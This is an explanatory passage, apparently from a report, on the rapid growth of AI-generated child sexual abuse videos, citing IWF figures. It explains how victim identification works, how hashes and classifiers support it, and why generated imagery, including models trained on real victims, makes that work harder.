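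Generated videos show how fast new material can appear. The IWF found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues quote this as a 26,362% rise. The percentage is large partly because the 2024 count was so small, but thousands of videos in a year is alarming regardless. The IWF reports that many of them show real and recognisable victims.

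Victim identification means finding out who a child in a picture or video is, so that somebody can protect them. Investigators look for clues such as a school uniform, a product sold in only one country or a voice in the background of a video. Hashes and classifiers can't identify the child, but they can support the investigation. A hash match shows that a picture is already known, and may show police that colleagues elsewhere have found the child. A classifier can flag a new picture so that investigators examine it sooner.

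Generative AI makes victim identification harder. Thorn compares the work to searching for a needle in a haystack, and generated pictures make the haystack bigger. Investigators may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, or dismiss a real photograph as a fake. Offenders also train models on pictures of real victims to produce new scenes of abuse. No hash list contains these pictures, so they can look like evidence of a new crime against a child whom the police rescued years ago.
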